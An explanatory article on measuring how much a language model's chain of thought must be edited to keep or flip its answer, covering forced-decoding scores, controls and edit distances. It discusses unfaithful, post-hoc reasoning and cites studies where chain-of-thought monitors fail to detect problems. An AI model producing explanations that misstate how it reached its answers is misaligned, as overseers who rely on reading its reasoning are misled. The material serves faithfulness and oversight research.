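# Measuring how much an explanation must be edited to keep or flip a language model's answer

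## What the measurement asks

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and many models now write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. This reasoning reads like an explanation of the answer but isn't guaranteed to be one. A direct way to find out how much the answer depends on it is to edit the reasoning, give the edited version to the same model with everything else unchanged, and record the answer. If we assign each edit a size, we can then find the size of the smallest edit that changes the answer.

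Let q be the question, c the explanation, a the answer the model gave, and c′ an edited version of c. A frozen scorer, which may be the model that wrote c or a different one, receives q and c′ and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its weights, prompt and answer template stay fixed, and only the explanation varies. The scorer "prefers" the answer with the highest probability.

### Explanations before and after the answer

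A model can write its explanation c and its answer a in either order. Ye and Durrett (2022) compared the two orders in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*. In the order they call explain-then-predict, the model writes the explanation first, so the explanation is in its context when it answers. In predict-then-explain, the model answers first, so the explanation cannot have influenced the answer.

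Even when an explanation was written after the answer a, an experimenter can place it before a and edit it. But the scorer is then responding to a text that played no part in producing a. If a few edits flip the answer, this shows that the text can steer a reader towards or away from a, but not why the model originally gave a.

Even when a model explains before it answers, the explanation may not have caused the answer, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The model may in effect settle on an answer from the question alone and then write reasoning that leads to it. They call such reasoning post-hoc, but note that it can still be faithful, and that reasoning that does affect the answer can still be unfaithful.

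Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a system that highlights random content words in its input when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlights help them recognize correct outputs, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. They also consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind.

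Jacovi and Goldberg draw some rules from this. A test of an explanation's faithfulness should not rely on human opinion of its quality. It should not use answer keys either, since a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. And it should measure degrees of faithfulness, because nearly every method will fail a strict yes-or-no standard. An editing measurement formally meets these rules, because nobody grades the prose, a is whatever the model answered, and the result is a number. That doesn't establish that the number measures faithfulness, since editing shows how the scorer's answer depends on the text it receives, and the original model may have reached a in some other way.

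### The flip cost

Two choices have to come before any number. The experimenter decides which edits to allow (replacing words, say, but not adding a sentence that states a different answer), and picks a cost function that gives each pair c, c′ an edit cost, with zero for no change. The flip cost is then

flip cost(c) = min { cost(c, c′) : c′ is allowed, and given q and c′ the scorer prefers an answer other than a }

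If no allowed edit changes the answer, the flip cost is infinite.

Suppose a language model is asked which of two invented villages, Tolby or Venn, is higher. It writes "Tolby lies at 210 metres. Venn lies at 340 metres." and answers Venn. The edit count is the number of words that someone must insert, delete or replace. If the scorer uses the stated heights, changing 340 to 140 gives Tolby the better score, so the edit count for flipping the answer is 1.

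*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a faithfulness metric as a function that takes an input, an answer, an explanation and a model, and returns a number. The flip cost also requires a set of allowed edits and a cost function. Two labs that choose these differently can get different flip costs from the same model and text without either making a mistake.

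The definition accepts any rival answer, but one can also name a rival b in advance and look for the smallest edit that makes the scorer prefer b. A question with five choices has four of these targeted measurements, and the flip cost is the smallest of them. The targeted version is sometimes more informative, because the edit that changes the answer from Venn to Tolby may have little in common with the edit that changes it to "both lie at the same height".

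### What it means for an answer to survive

A keep edit is an allowed edit after which the scorer still prefers a. The question of how much editing an answer survives can be read in at least three ways, which give different results.

On one reading it asks for a budget: the largest amount such that every allowed edit costing less than that amount keeps the answer. This is the flip cost again under another description. Write F for the flip cost and B for a proposed budget. If B is no greater than F, then no edit costing less than B can flip the answer, because such an edit would be cheaper than the cheapest flip. If B is greater than F, then the cheapest flip itself costs less than B, and the guarantee fails. So the largest budget that works is F exactly. (This assumes that a cheapest flip exists, as it does whenever a length limit leaves finitely many allowed texts.)

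The same equivalence appears in research on explaining simpler classifiers. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, review the problem of deciding whether some change of size at most k produces a different output, which theorists call Minimum Change Required. If the answer is no, every change within k leaves the output unchanged. Similarly, *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) notes that if an adversarial example (a small change to the input that fools the classifier) exists within some distance, then so does a contrastive explanation.

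A single edit of size 7 that flips the answer refutes any claim that the answer survives all edits up to size 10. But if a thousand edits of size 7 or less fail to flip the answer, that doesn't establish that it survives all such edits, unless those thousand were the only ones possible.

On a second reading, the measurement is the size of the largest single edit that keeps the answer. This number can be large even when a tiny edit would flip the answer. In the example of the two villages, replacing the whole explanation with "Anyone walking from the church in Tolby to the church in Venn climbs 130 metres" takes thirteen word edits, and a competent scorer still answers Venn, even though one well-chosen word was enough to flip the answer. If the rules allow insertions, adding a paragraph about the weather makes the keep edit larger still, and the limit on length may be the only bound on its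 size.

When the cost counts whole words and edits of every size are available, the largest keep edit costs at least F − 1, because every edit with a cost below F keeps the answer. Geometrically, F is the distance from c to the nearest text where the answer changes, and the cost of the largest keep edit is the distance from c to the farthest text where it doesn't. If the region of texts that keep the answer is long and narrow, c can be close to one edge but far from a corner, so the second distance can be much larger than F.

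The second reading is known in earlier research as semi-factual, or "even if", explanation, as in "even if you had earned three times as much, the bank would have refused you." *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (2020) scores methods by the total pixel change they can make to an image before its classification changes, with larger changes scoring better. Artelt and colleagues list the corresponding decision problem as Maximum Change Allowed, and add that the field has no agreed formal definition of a semi-factual. Another candidate they describe is the smallest set of features that fixes the output whatever values the rest take. Applied to a chain of thought, this definition would give a third quantity, the fewest sentences sufficient for the answer.

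The third reading applies when the scorer, given the unedited c, prefers an answer other than a. The flip cost is then zero, because there is nothing left to flip. The useful number is instead the repair cost, the lowest cost of any allowed edit that makes the scorer prefer a. It resembles what Artelt and colleagues call recourse, advice on how to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one.

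Ye and Durrett often found that a model's explanation did not support its own answer. On a synthetic task, where rules could check the logic, the explanations that InstructGPT (an instruction-following relative of GPT-3) wrote before answering supported its answer in only 64.8 percent of cases. On another task, the model had to say whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. It wrote that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, then answered Atzerodt, even though those dates make Johnson older.

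Given this text, a scorer that reads dates correctly will choose Johnson, and changing one digit, 1835 to 1805, repairs the explanation. But if the frozen scorer is InstructGPT itself, with its original prompt and still always taking the most probable next token, the explanation needs no edits, because that model already answered Atzerodt given exactly those words. So a repair requires edits only if the scorer reaches its answer differently from how a was produced: with another model, with another template, or from an explanation that was written after the answer. Even if a person judges the explanation inconsistent, the scorer must still be run to measure the repair.

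### Where the measure comes from

The idea of a smallest change that alters a decision entered this field through automated decisions about people. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling someone refused a loan what would have had to be different for them to get it, without explaining the model's internal logic. They called this a counterfactual explanation. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that they would have got the loan with £45,000. They held that an ideal explanation describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different. The phrase comes from philosophy, where Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis analysed the statement "if A were so, B would be so" as true when B holds in all the worlds closest to ours in which A holds (*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*,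 2026).

Wachter and colleagues turned the idea into an optimisation problem for numerical data. David Martens and Foster Provost had earlier worked with text, removing words from web pages until a classifier no longer labelled them "adult". Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, later searched for small, fluent rewrites of an input that change a fixed model's prediction.

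Wachter and colleagues observed that an adversarial perturbation, the barely visible change that makes an image classifier mislabel a picture, is also a counterfactual. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) makes the same identification formally, since generating either one means looking for the nearest input that the network puts in a different class. Yet a counterfactual seems to explain a decision, while an adversarial perturbation seems to expose a defect. Wachter and colleagues suggested that the perturbed images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that whether a counterfactual describes a possible world matters at least as much as whether that world is close to the actual one. The definition of flip cost therefore specifies the set of allowed edits separately from the cost, because a low-cost edit can still produce a text that no model would ever write.

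All of this work edits the input. Lanham and colleagues instead edited the chain of thought, which they cut short, corrupted or reworded before asking for the answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports similar experiments on newer models, interrupting a model's own reasoning at fixed points with seven kinds of change, and finds that models mostly recover. Both groups chose the kinds of edit beforehand and measured their effect on the answers, rather than searching for the smallest edit that would flip an answer. Measuring how much an explanation must be edited to flip the answer combines that search, which comes from the older work on inputs, with the editing of reasoning in these experiments. The combination seems to have no settled name.

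### What an overseer could learn from it

The measurement's practical use is in oversight. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that reading a model's chain of thought has become a key oversight tool, but that correct answers in grade-school mathematics often come with invalid reasoning, more often on harder problems. Someone who finds a faulty step above a correct answer would like to know whether the answer depended on that step. If rewriting the step in several different ways never changes the answer, the step probably didn't affect it, at least for this scorer. If changing two words of the step flips the answer, steps like it deserve attention. The result is harder to interpret when the whole explanation must be edited heavily to flip the answer. The scorer may be ignoring the text, or the text may support the answer in several places, all of which must be changed.

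An overseer also needs more than an answer that depends on the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that even a readable and faithful chain of thought helps only if a monitor (the person or program doing the checking) can use it to detect dangerous behaviour. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) give an example of poor monitoring. They had a reasoning model, DeepSeek-14B, look for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal signal associated with identifying a vulnerability changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the stated step mattered to the outcome. A jury of three other language models then graded the analyses, with access to the code, the reasoning,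 the answer and the reference answer. The jury agreed with human graders 42 percent of the time, less than the 53 percent it would have scored by always guessing the most common grade.

In the other experiment, where the question came with a hint attributed to an authority, the monitor did distinguish cases where the answer had changed from cases where it had not. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result gave no evidence that reading the reasoning had helped.

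## Scoring an answer by forced decoding

We could find out which answer a scorer prefers by letting it write one, but this wouldn't tell us how close the other answers came. Forced decoding does. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including tokens it would not have chosen, so we can feed it any answer we like and read off how probable each piece of that answer was. The procedure has four steps:

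1. Give the scorer the question q and the explanation c, and end the explanation. Reasoning models have a special marker for the end of their thinking, which we insert ourselves.
2. Append a fixed answer prompt k, such as "Final answer:".
3. Feed in a candidate answer b one token at a time, recording the probability the model gave each token just before receiving it.
4. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities, and repeat for every other candidate.

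In symbols, with b₁, b₂, … as the tokens of b,

score(b; c) = Σₜ log p(bₜ | q, c, k, b₁, …, bₜ₋₁)

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the score is the log-probability that the model would write exactly b immediately after k. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a score of this form in *Echoes within the Reasoning*, which is about watermarking, or hiding an owner's mark in a model's output. They keep k fixed so that a change in the score reflects the text they are studying, not the format of the answer.

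The answer prompt can be as short as two words, as in *STEP* (2026), a method for predicting whether a model's answer will be correct. Lanham and colleagues asked for "the single, most likely answer" and then wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, stopping after an opening bracket so that the next token would be the letter of an option.

### The answer margin

The answer margin compares the original answer a with its strongest rival:

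margin(c) = score(a; c) − max { score(b; c) : b is a candidate other than a }

In the two-village example, suppose the scorer gives Venn a probability of 0.90 and Tolby 0.08 with the original explanation (these numbers are made up). The margin is log(0.90/0.08), or about 2.4, so Venn is about 11 times as probable as Tolby. After someone changes 340 to 140, the scorer gives Venn 0.20 and Tolby 0.75. The margin is now about −1.3, and the answer flips to Tolby because the margin is below zero.

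Some researchers rescale the candidates' probabilities so that they add up to one. *STEP* does this, and so does *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) for questions with four options. Dividing every probability by the same total doesn't change the margin, but it can hide how unlikely all the candidates were. If the scorer gives two options probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, rescaling turns them into 67 and 33 percent, which looks like a clear preference even though the model would almost certainly have written something else. The candidates' total probability is worth recording before rescaling, because a low total usually means that the answer prompt doesn't suit the model.

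### Which answers compete

A closed list of options makes the margin easy to compute, but it also forces the scorer to choose a listed option when the edited reasoning leads to an answer that isn't listed. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, 30 percent of a population own a television, 24 percent of those own at least four, and the task is to find what share of the population owns at least four. The answer is 7.2 percent. They changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning and let the model continue. It reached 6 percent, which was not among the five options, and then chose 4.67 percent. They describe this as picking the nearest option, although the original answer, 7.2, is slightly nearer to 6. The edit changed the answer, but which option the model chose, and perhaps whether the answer flipped at all, depended on the other options in the list.

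When answers are open-ended, we can't list every rival. We can instead let the scorer generate its own answer after k and check whether it means the same as a. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) does this by taking the most probable token at each step and using a separate checker to decide whether two answers are equivalent. To get a margin as well, we can collect the answers the scorer generates for many versions of the explanation and score all of them under each version. Any error from a missing rival makes the margin too large, and so overstates how much editing is needed to flip the answer.

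Reading only the first token of each answer saves time and works for option letters, but different open answers can start with the same token. Scalena and colleagues found that other answers shared their first token with the final answer at an average rate of 9 percent, and discarded the reasoning traces where this happened. Scoring whole answers avoids the problem as long as each candidate finishes with an end marker. Without one, the score for "Venn" also includes the probability of "Venn and Tolby are equally high".

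### Length and spelling

Every extra token lowers the summed score or leaves it unchanged, because no probability exceeds one. This seems to put longer answers at a disadvantage, so a common correction is to divide the score by the number of tokens. Doing so can reverse the ranking. Suppose the rival to Venn is "both lie at the same height", each word is one token, and we leave out the end markers.

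| Answer | Token probabilities | Summed log-probability | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venn | 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| both lie at the same height | 0.30, then 0.95 five times | −1.46 | −0.24 |

Venn's margin over the longer answer is 0.95 with the sum but −0.27 with the per-token average, so using the average would make us record a flip before any edit. Yet the model would write "Venn" 60 percent of the time and the longer answer only 23 percent. The longer answer has the better average because its last five words are easy to predict once the model has written "both", but those words don't help us tell which answer is more likely.

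The summed score is therefore the better default, because it is the log-probability of the model generating that exact answer. Length normalisation makes more sense when the candidates are paraphrases of different lengths and nobody expects the model to produce any of them word for word. If each answer can be given a one-token label, the two methods give the same score.

One answer can also have several spellings. Suppose the scorer gives "0.5" a probability of 0.25, "1/2" a probability of 0.20, and the wrong answer "0.4" a probability of 0.35. The most probable single string is "0.4", but one half is the more probable answer, with a total of 0.45 when we add its two spellings before taking the logarithm. An edit that only replaces "0.5" with "1/2" in the explanation could move probability from one spelling to the other, and a scorer that includes only one of them would then record a flip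 even though the answer hadn't changed. So the candidate list should group equivalent strings and sum their probabilities, not their logarithms. The sum doesn't count any probability twice if each string is scored with its end marker, because the model's output can then match only one of them.

### The question-only control

A scorer may give the same answer without any explanation. To check this, we run a question-only control, in which we give the scorer the question, an empty explanation and the same answer prompt, and compute the margin for answer a as before.

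If the question-only margin is negative, the scorer picks a only with the explanation. Deleting the whole explanation then flips the answer, so if the rules allow that deletion, the flip cost can't exceed the cost of making it. If the margin is strongly positive, deleting the whole explanation doesn't change the answer, and a flip requires text that favours a rival answer. A high flip cost then reflects the scorer's preference for a from the question alone as much as it reflects the explanation.

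The second situation is common. Lanham and colleagues found that a 2023 model's chain of thought changed its answer in under 10 percent of cases on three sets of school science questions, but in more than 60 percent on algebra word problems. For forecasting questions, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that an answer forced without reasoning matched the model's most common answer with reasoning 67 percent of the time. Reasoning can still have an effect when the answers match. In the same experiment, it concentrated probability on the leading candidate for two-thirds of the questions, which is visible in the margin but not in the answer.

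The control has its own weakness, since an empty explanation is an unusual input for a reasoning model, especially with a prompt such as "Based on the reasoning so far". Lanham and colleagues also tried replacing the explanation with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest explanation. Accuracy didn't improve, and on some tasks it fell slightly, possibly because the training data contained no such text. Running both versions gives some idea of how much of the result comes from the control being unusual.

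### What has to stay frozen

The margins before and after an edit are comparable only if the edit is the sole difference between them. Besides the weights, this means keeping the following fixed:

- the whole prompt, including any hidden instructions or worked examples
- the template, with its markers for the start and end of thinking
- the answer prompt k
- the candidate list, its accepted spellings and the order of the options
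- numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic and the number of texts the hardware processes at once.

The last item matters because computers round at each step, so the same sum done in a different order can come out slightly differently. The effect on a log-probability is usually small, but it can change which answer scores higher when the margin is close to zero. Scoring the unedited explanation several times, in different batches, shows how large the effect is on a given machine.

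The choice of scorer matters even when the scorer is frozen. If it is not the model that wrote the explanation, the margin measures the text's effect on a different model, which may know more or less about the subject. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave reasoning traces from stronger models to weaker ones. On their own, the weaker models solved between 16 and 46 percent of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. With a complete trace, they came on average within 0.2 percentage points of the model that had written it. A scorer can evidently follow an explanation to an answer it would seldom reach on its own.

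On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge, the weaker models differed before they had seen any of the trace, and mostly kept their order as they saw more of it. The amount of editing needed to flip such a scorer's answer therefore reflects the scorer's own knowledge as well as the text. The question-only control has to be run on the same scorer, because running it on the writer won't show what the scorer already knew. Letting the scorer abstain may also help. Boppana and colleagues had a second model read partial reasoning and name the answer the reasoning pointed to, with "N/A" as an option to discourage the model from solving the problem itself.

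### Which models allow it

To run the procedure exactly, we need to insert edited text into the model's reasoning, write the start of its answer, and read the log-probabilities of the tokens we supply. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model by downloading its parameters and running it on their own hardware. Scalena, Boppana, Cheng and their colleagues all used open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS.

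Hosted models are less certain to support this kind of scoring. Lu and colleagues describe access to log-probabilities as a practical assumption for many commercial interfaces, but a service may return them only for the most probable tokens, and their own detector uses the top 40. If a candidate falls outside that set, we know only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one shown. Log-probabilities are also of little use here if the service won't accept edited reasoning. So even when a provider says it offers log-probabilities, one has to test whether the exact model version can act as a frozen scorer.

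When a service returns only text, we can still estimate an answer's probability by sampling many times and counting how often that answer appears. With 100 samples and two equally likely answers, the standard error of each estimated probability is 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large change, but not to compare hundreds of edits with similar effects. An answer that never appears in the sample also has no usable score.

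### Forced and free answers

Forced decoding makes the scorer answer at the end of the edited text. Left alone, a reasoning model might have continued, noticed that a product was wrong, and recalculated it before answering. The probability of b under free continuation is

p_free(b) = Σᵣ p(r | q, c) · p(b | q, c, r)

where r stands for everything the model might write between the supplied text and the answer. There are far too many continuations to list. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, estimate this quantity by sampling continuations and counting the answers. A fixed set of rules converts each written answer to a label, which also takes care of different spellings.

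Forced decoding and free continuation can give very different results on the same text. Cheng and colleagues cut each trace into ten segments and showed weaker models more and more of it, either closing the reasoning and forcing an answer or leaving it open for the model to continue. On AIME problems that the writer of the trace had solved and the weaker model solved at some point, 94.5 percent of first correct answers under forcing came only once the trace had stated the answer, while 88 percent under free continuation came before that. So on hard mathematics a forced score may mostly measure whether the text states the answer, and a closing line that states it can affect the score more than the rest of the text. The pattern was weaker on MMLU-Pro, where 64 percent of first correct answers under forcing came before the trace had stated the answer.

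Forcing measures only how this text affects the scorer's answer, while free continuation also measures the scorer's ability to recover from a bad edit, so neither is simply the correct method. The models that von Recum and colleagues interrupted mostly recovered. When Lanham and colleagues added mistakes, they combined the two methods by letting the model rewrite everything after the mistake before asking for an answer.

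Forced decoding is the practical choice for measuring flip costs because a search may need to score thousands of edits, and forcing takes one pass through the model per candidate answer, or a single pass for all of them when the answers are option letters. Once the search has found a flip that takes little editing, a few dozen free continuations from the edited text will show whether the model still gives the new answer when it can generate objections. If it doesn't, the forced flip cost still measures how much editing changes the answer under forced decoding, but it would be misleading as a prediction of what the model does in ordinary use.

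Forcing can also interfere with what it is meant to measure. Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. In smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, while the accuracy of the forced answers stayed about the same for much of it. They suggest that the forcing prompt may be the cause, because it interrupts the model with text the model would not have written at that point. If so, a weak forced margin may partly reflect the interruption.

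### How stable forced answers are

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked how a forced answer changes as a chain of thought grows. They split complete reasoning traces from Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models into sentences and forced an answer before the first sentence and after each one. For multiple-choice questions, they supplied the start of a short structured record whose next token had to be a letter, and took the most probable letter. For mathematics, they used only problems with single-token answers. They also had the models write search queries and choose software tools from a list.

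With Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, they report that the forced answer changed in only 32 percent of cases on average, and that the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. But the results varied widely by task. The forced answer never changed in 98 percent of the tool choices, 59 percent of the multiple-choice questions and 19 percent of the mathematics problems. Removing all of the reasoning lowered this model's accuracy by 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 60 on the mathematics, so on the mathematics at least, the model was not just explaining a decision it had already made.

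An answer that never changes isn't necessarily correct either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the answer never changed in 39 percent of traces, yet only 5 percent of final answers were correct. Datta and colleagues also recorded only the leading answer, not its margin, so a leading answer with 30 percent probability counts the same as one with 99 percent.

Datta and colleagues also counted how often the forced answer changed and then returned to its previous value after at most three sentences, a result that matters more for flip costs. This happened roughly three times per trace for multiple-choice questions and mathematics. Depending on the model, the count was between 1.0 and 2.3 for multiple choice and between 3.4 and 5.8 for mathematics. It rose to about 7 on harder benchmarks and was below 0.5 for searches and tools.

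They interpret these brief changes as local instability and filter them out by accepting a new answer only if it persists for several sentences. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, this reduces the average number of changes per trace from 7.2 to 1.6. Some of the changes it removes may be real, however. Scalena and colleagues also forced answers after each sentence, though they excluded traces where the reasoning made little difference. They found that GPT-OSS-20B often went through temporary answers that it gave high probability, 0.69 on average. When it solved the same problem twice, 71 percent of the temporary answers in either trace appeared in both, for a typical pair. Random fluctuation wouldn't produce this much overlap, and the model seems instead to pass through the same few wrong answers on each attempt.

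Which interpretation is right doesn't matter much for a flip cost. If one more sentence of a model's own reasoning can change the forced answer and the next can change it back, a small edit can presumably do the same, so merely crossing zero is a noisy criterion for a flip. Searching for the lowest-cost edit makes the noise worse, because the search keeps the lowest-cost crossing even if it is accidental. If one harmless edit in a hundred pushes the margin below zero by accident, and these accidents are independent, someone who tries 500 harmless edits has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one "flip".

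A stricter rule is to count a flip only when the margin falls below −δ, for a positive δ chosen in advance. With δ = 0.69, the rival must be at least about twice as probable as the original answer. We should choose δ by measuring how far the margin moves under edits that ought not to matter, such as changes of punctuation, repeated with two or three differently worded answer prompts. Raising δ can only raise the flip cost or leave it unchanged, so reporting the flip cost at several values of δ shows how much the result depends on near-ties. Datta and colleagues could check whether a new answer lasted for several sentences. An edited explanation has no later sentences to check, but we can reword the edit in a few ways and require most of the versions to flip the answer too.

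## Which edits are allowed and what they cost

The simplest way to measure the size of an edit is to count changes to the text.

### Levenshtein distance

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) applies it to tokens to decide whether a model has reproduced a memorised passage almost exactly. The paper also uses the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two texts of equal length differ. The Hamming distance works poorly for edited explanations because inserting a word near the start moves every later word out of position.

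The usual way to compute the Levenshtein distance is the Wagner–Fischer algorithm, which fills in a table. Suppose the original text is "Venn is higher", the edited text is "Venn is not lower", and we count words. The cell in row i and column j holds the distance between the first i words of the original and the first j words of the edited text:

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + m }

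Here m is 0 if the two words match and 1 if they don't. The three options correspond to deleting a word, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. The first row and column count upwards because it takes j insertions to turn an empty text into j words.

| | (empty) | Venn | is | not | lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Venn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| is | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
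| higher | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom-right cell gives the distance, 2. We can list the edits by tracing back through the cells that produced it, though sometimes more than one list is possible. Here we could either insert "not" and replace "higher" with "lower", or replace "higher" with "not" and insert "lower". Two 300-word texts need a table of 90,000 cells, which takes very little time to fill compared with running the scorer.

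An edit that negates the original sentence can cost less than one that nearly preserves its meaning. For example, "Venn is not higher" costs 1, while "Venn is not lower" costs 2.

### Characters, tokens, words or steps

The same algorithm works on characters, tokens, words or whole reasoning steps. The choice matters, as four edits to "Tolby lies at 210 metres. Venn lies at 340 metres." show:

| Edit | Characters | Words | Sentences | Higher village in the edited text |
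|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 340 to 140 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tolby |
| Exchange the two names | 10 | 2 | 2 | Tolby |
| Write "m" for "metres" both times | 10 | 2 | 2 | Venn |
| Reverse the order of the sentences | 14 | 4 | 2 | Venn |

Exchanging the names reverses the conclusion and abbreviating "metres" doesn't change it, yet the two edits are the same size in all three units. The largest edit in the table makes no important change.

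If edits are counted in characters, the size of a change depends on how the words happen to be spelled. Changing "now" to "not" counts as 1 edit, and changing "Venn" to "Tolby" counts as 5. Tokens are the units the scorer takes as input, and they are convenient for a search that swaps tokens. But different models divide text differently, so "340" may be one token for one scorer and three for another. This makes token counts hard to compare between scorers.

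Counting words avoids this problem but requires a rule for formulas, because "340−210=130" has no spaces and would otherwise count as a single word. Counting steps suits experiments that replace whole sentences, but then correcting one digit counts as much as rewriting the whole sentence. For ordinary prose, counting words is probably the best default, with each number and operator in a formula counted separately.

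### Length and weights

Changing one word matters more in a ten-word explanation than in a thousand-word one, so researchers often divide the distance by the length of the longer text. *Assessing evaluation procedures for individual researchers* (2015) reports normalised distances, measured in characters, of less than 0.8 between a passage from the United States Declaration of Independence and an equally long one from Dante's *Divine Comedy*, and about 0.9 between two random strings. A normalised distance of 0.5 is therefore more than half the distance between unrelated texts.

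Dividing the number of edited words by the explanation's length can mislead when we compare models. Suppose two models rely on the same figure, but one writes 10 words of explanation and the other 100. Changing that figure gives an edit size of 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so the wordier model's answer looks ten times as easy to flip.

Dividing by the length of the longer text can also change which edit counts as smallest. In a ten-word explanation, five replacements score 5/10, or 0.5, while six insertions score 6/16, or about 0.38. Dividing by the length of the original text avoids this, because every edit of the same explanation then has the same divisor.

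Dividing Levenshtein distance by the longer text's length also breaks the triangle inequality, which the ordinary distance obeys: going from one text to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. In characters, "ab" is 1/3 from "aba", and "aba" is 1/3 from "ba", but "ab" is 2/2 from "ba". A search that edits in stages and adds up the normalised distances could therefore report a smaller total than the direct distance for the same change. *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* (2015) notes that violations are infrequent when texts have similar lengths, as an explanation and a light edit of it do. For cases where the inequality matters, *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric* (2022) proves that an older normalisation, which divides by the number of operations in the alignment, including words kept unchanged, obeys it as long as every edit has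 the same weight. The simplest solution is to report the number of edits and the length of the explanation separately.

We can also weight edits differently by replacing the 1s in the algorithm with other numbers. Changing a comma might have a weight of 0.1, an ordinary word 1, and a number or a "not" 5. We have to fix the weights before we look at the scorer's answers. If we raise the weight of "not" because it keeps flipping the answer, the flip cost will partly measure our own adjustment. Raising a replacement's weight above the combined weight of a deletion and an insertion has no further effect, because the algorithm will delete the old word and insert the new one instead.

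### Distances based on meaning

Another approach is to measure how much an edit changes the meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The similarity of two texts is usually the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. One minus the similarity serves as a distance.

Embeddings often handle "not" poorly. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated a paraphrase as almost identical to this sentence, at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. But eight of nine embedding models placed the negated sentence closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth placed the two equally close.

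The example is somewhat worse than the general pattern. In a large set of sentence pairs, the models put the paraphrase closer than the negation for 77 percent of the pairs that people rated above 0.8. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time. So in a typical embedding, adding "not" moves a sentence about as far as changing some details does.

Similarity scores can miss a negation even more easily in a longer text. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars has a similarity of 0.96 to the same sentence with the words "very well" added. Negating one of the two sentences raises the similarity to 0.98. Training an embedding model on negated sentences can help. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes one such model, whose similarities had a correlation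 of 0.72 with human ratings on the study's own test set.

Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, instead compare texts claim by claim. A separate model estimates whether each claim entails the other, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The distance between claims x and y is

d(x, y) = 1 − ½ [ p(x entails y) + p(y entails x) ]

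"Venn is higher than Tolby" and "Tolby is lower than Venn" entail each other, so the distance d between them should be close to 0. Adding "not" to either one should bring d close to 1. "Venn lies at 340 metres" entails "Venn lies above 300 metres" but not the reverse, so d is about 0.5. To compare whole explanations, Shukla and colleagues match the claims in order so that the total distance is as small as possible, counting 1 for each unmatched claim, and divide that total by the length of the longer list. Apart from the division, this is the Wagner–Fischer algorithm with claims in place of words and d as the weight of a replacement. They use it to compare several solutions to the same problem, but it could also be used to weight edits.

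Entailment measures some edits poorly too. Changing 340 metres to 341 contradicts the original as completely as changing it to 140, so both edits have a cost of about 1, although only the second affects which village is higher. The entailment model also makes mistakes, and a search for the lowest-cost flip will tend to find texts where it underestimates the change.

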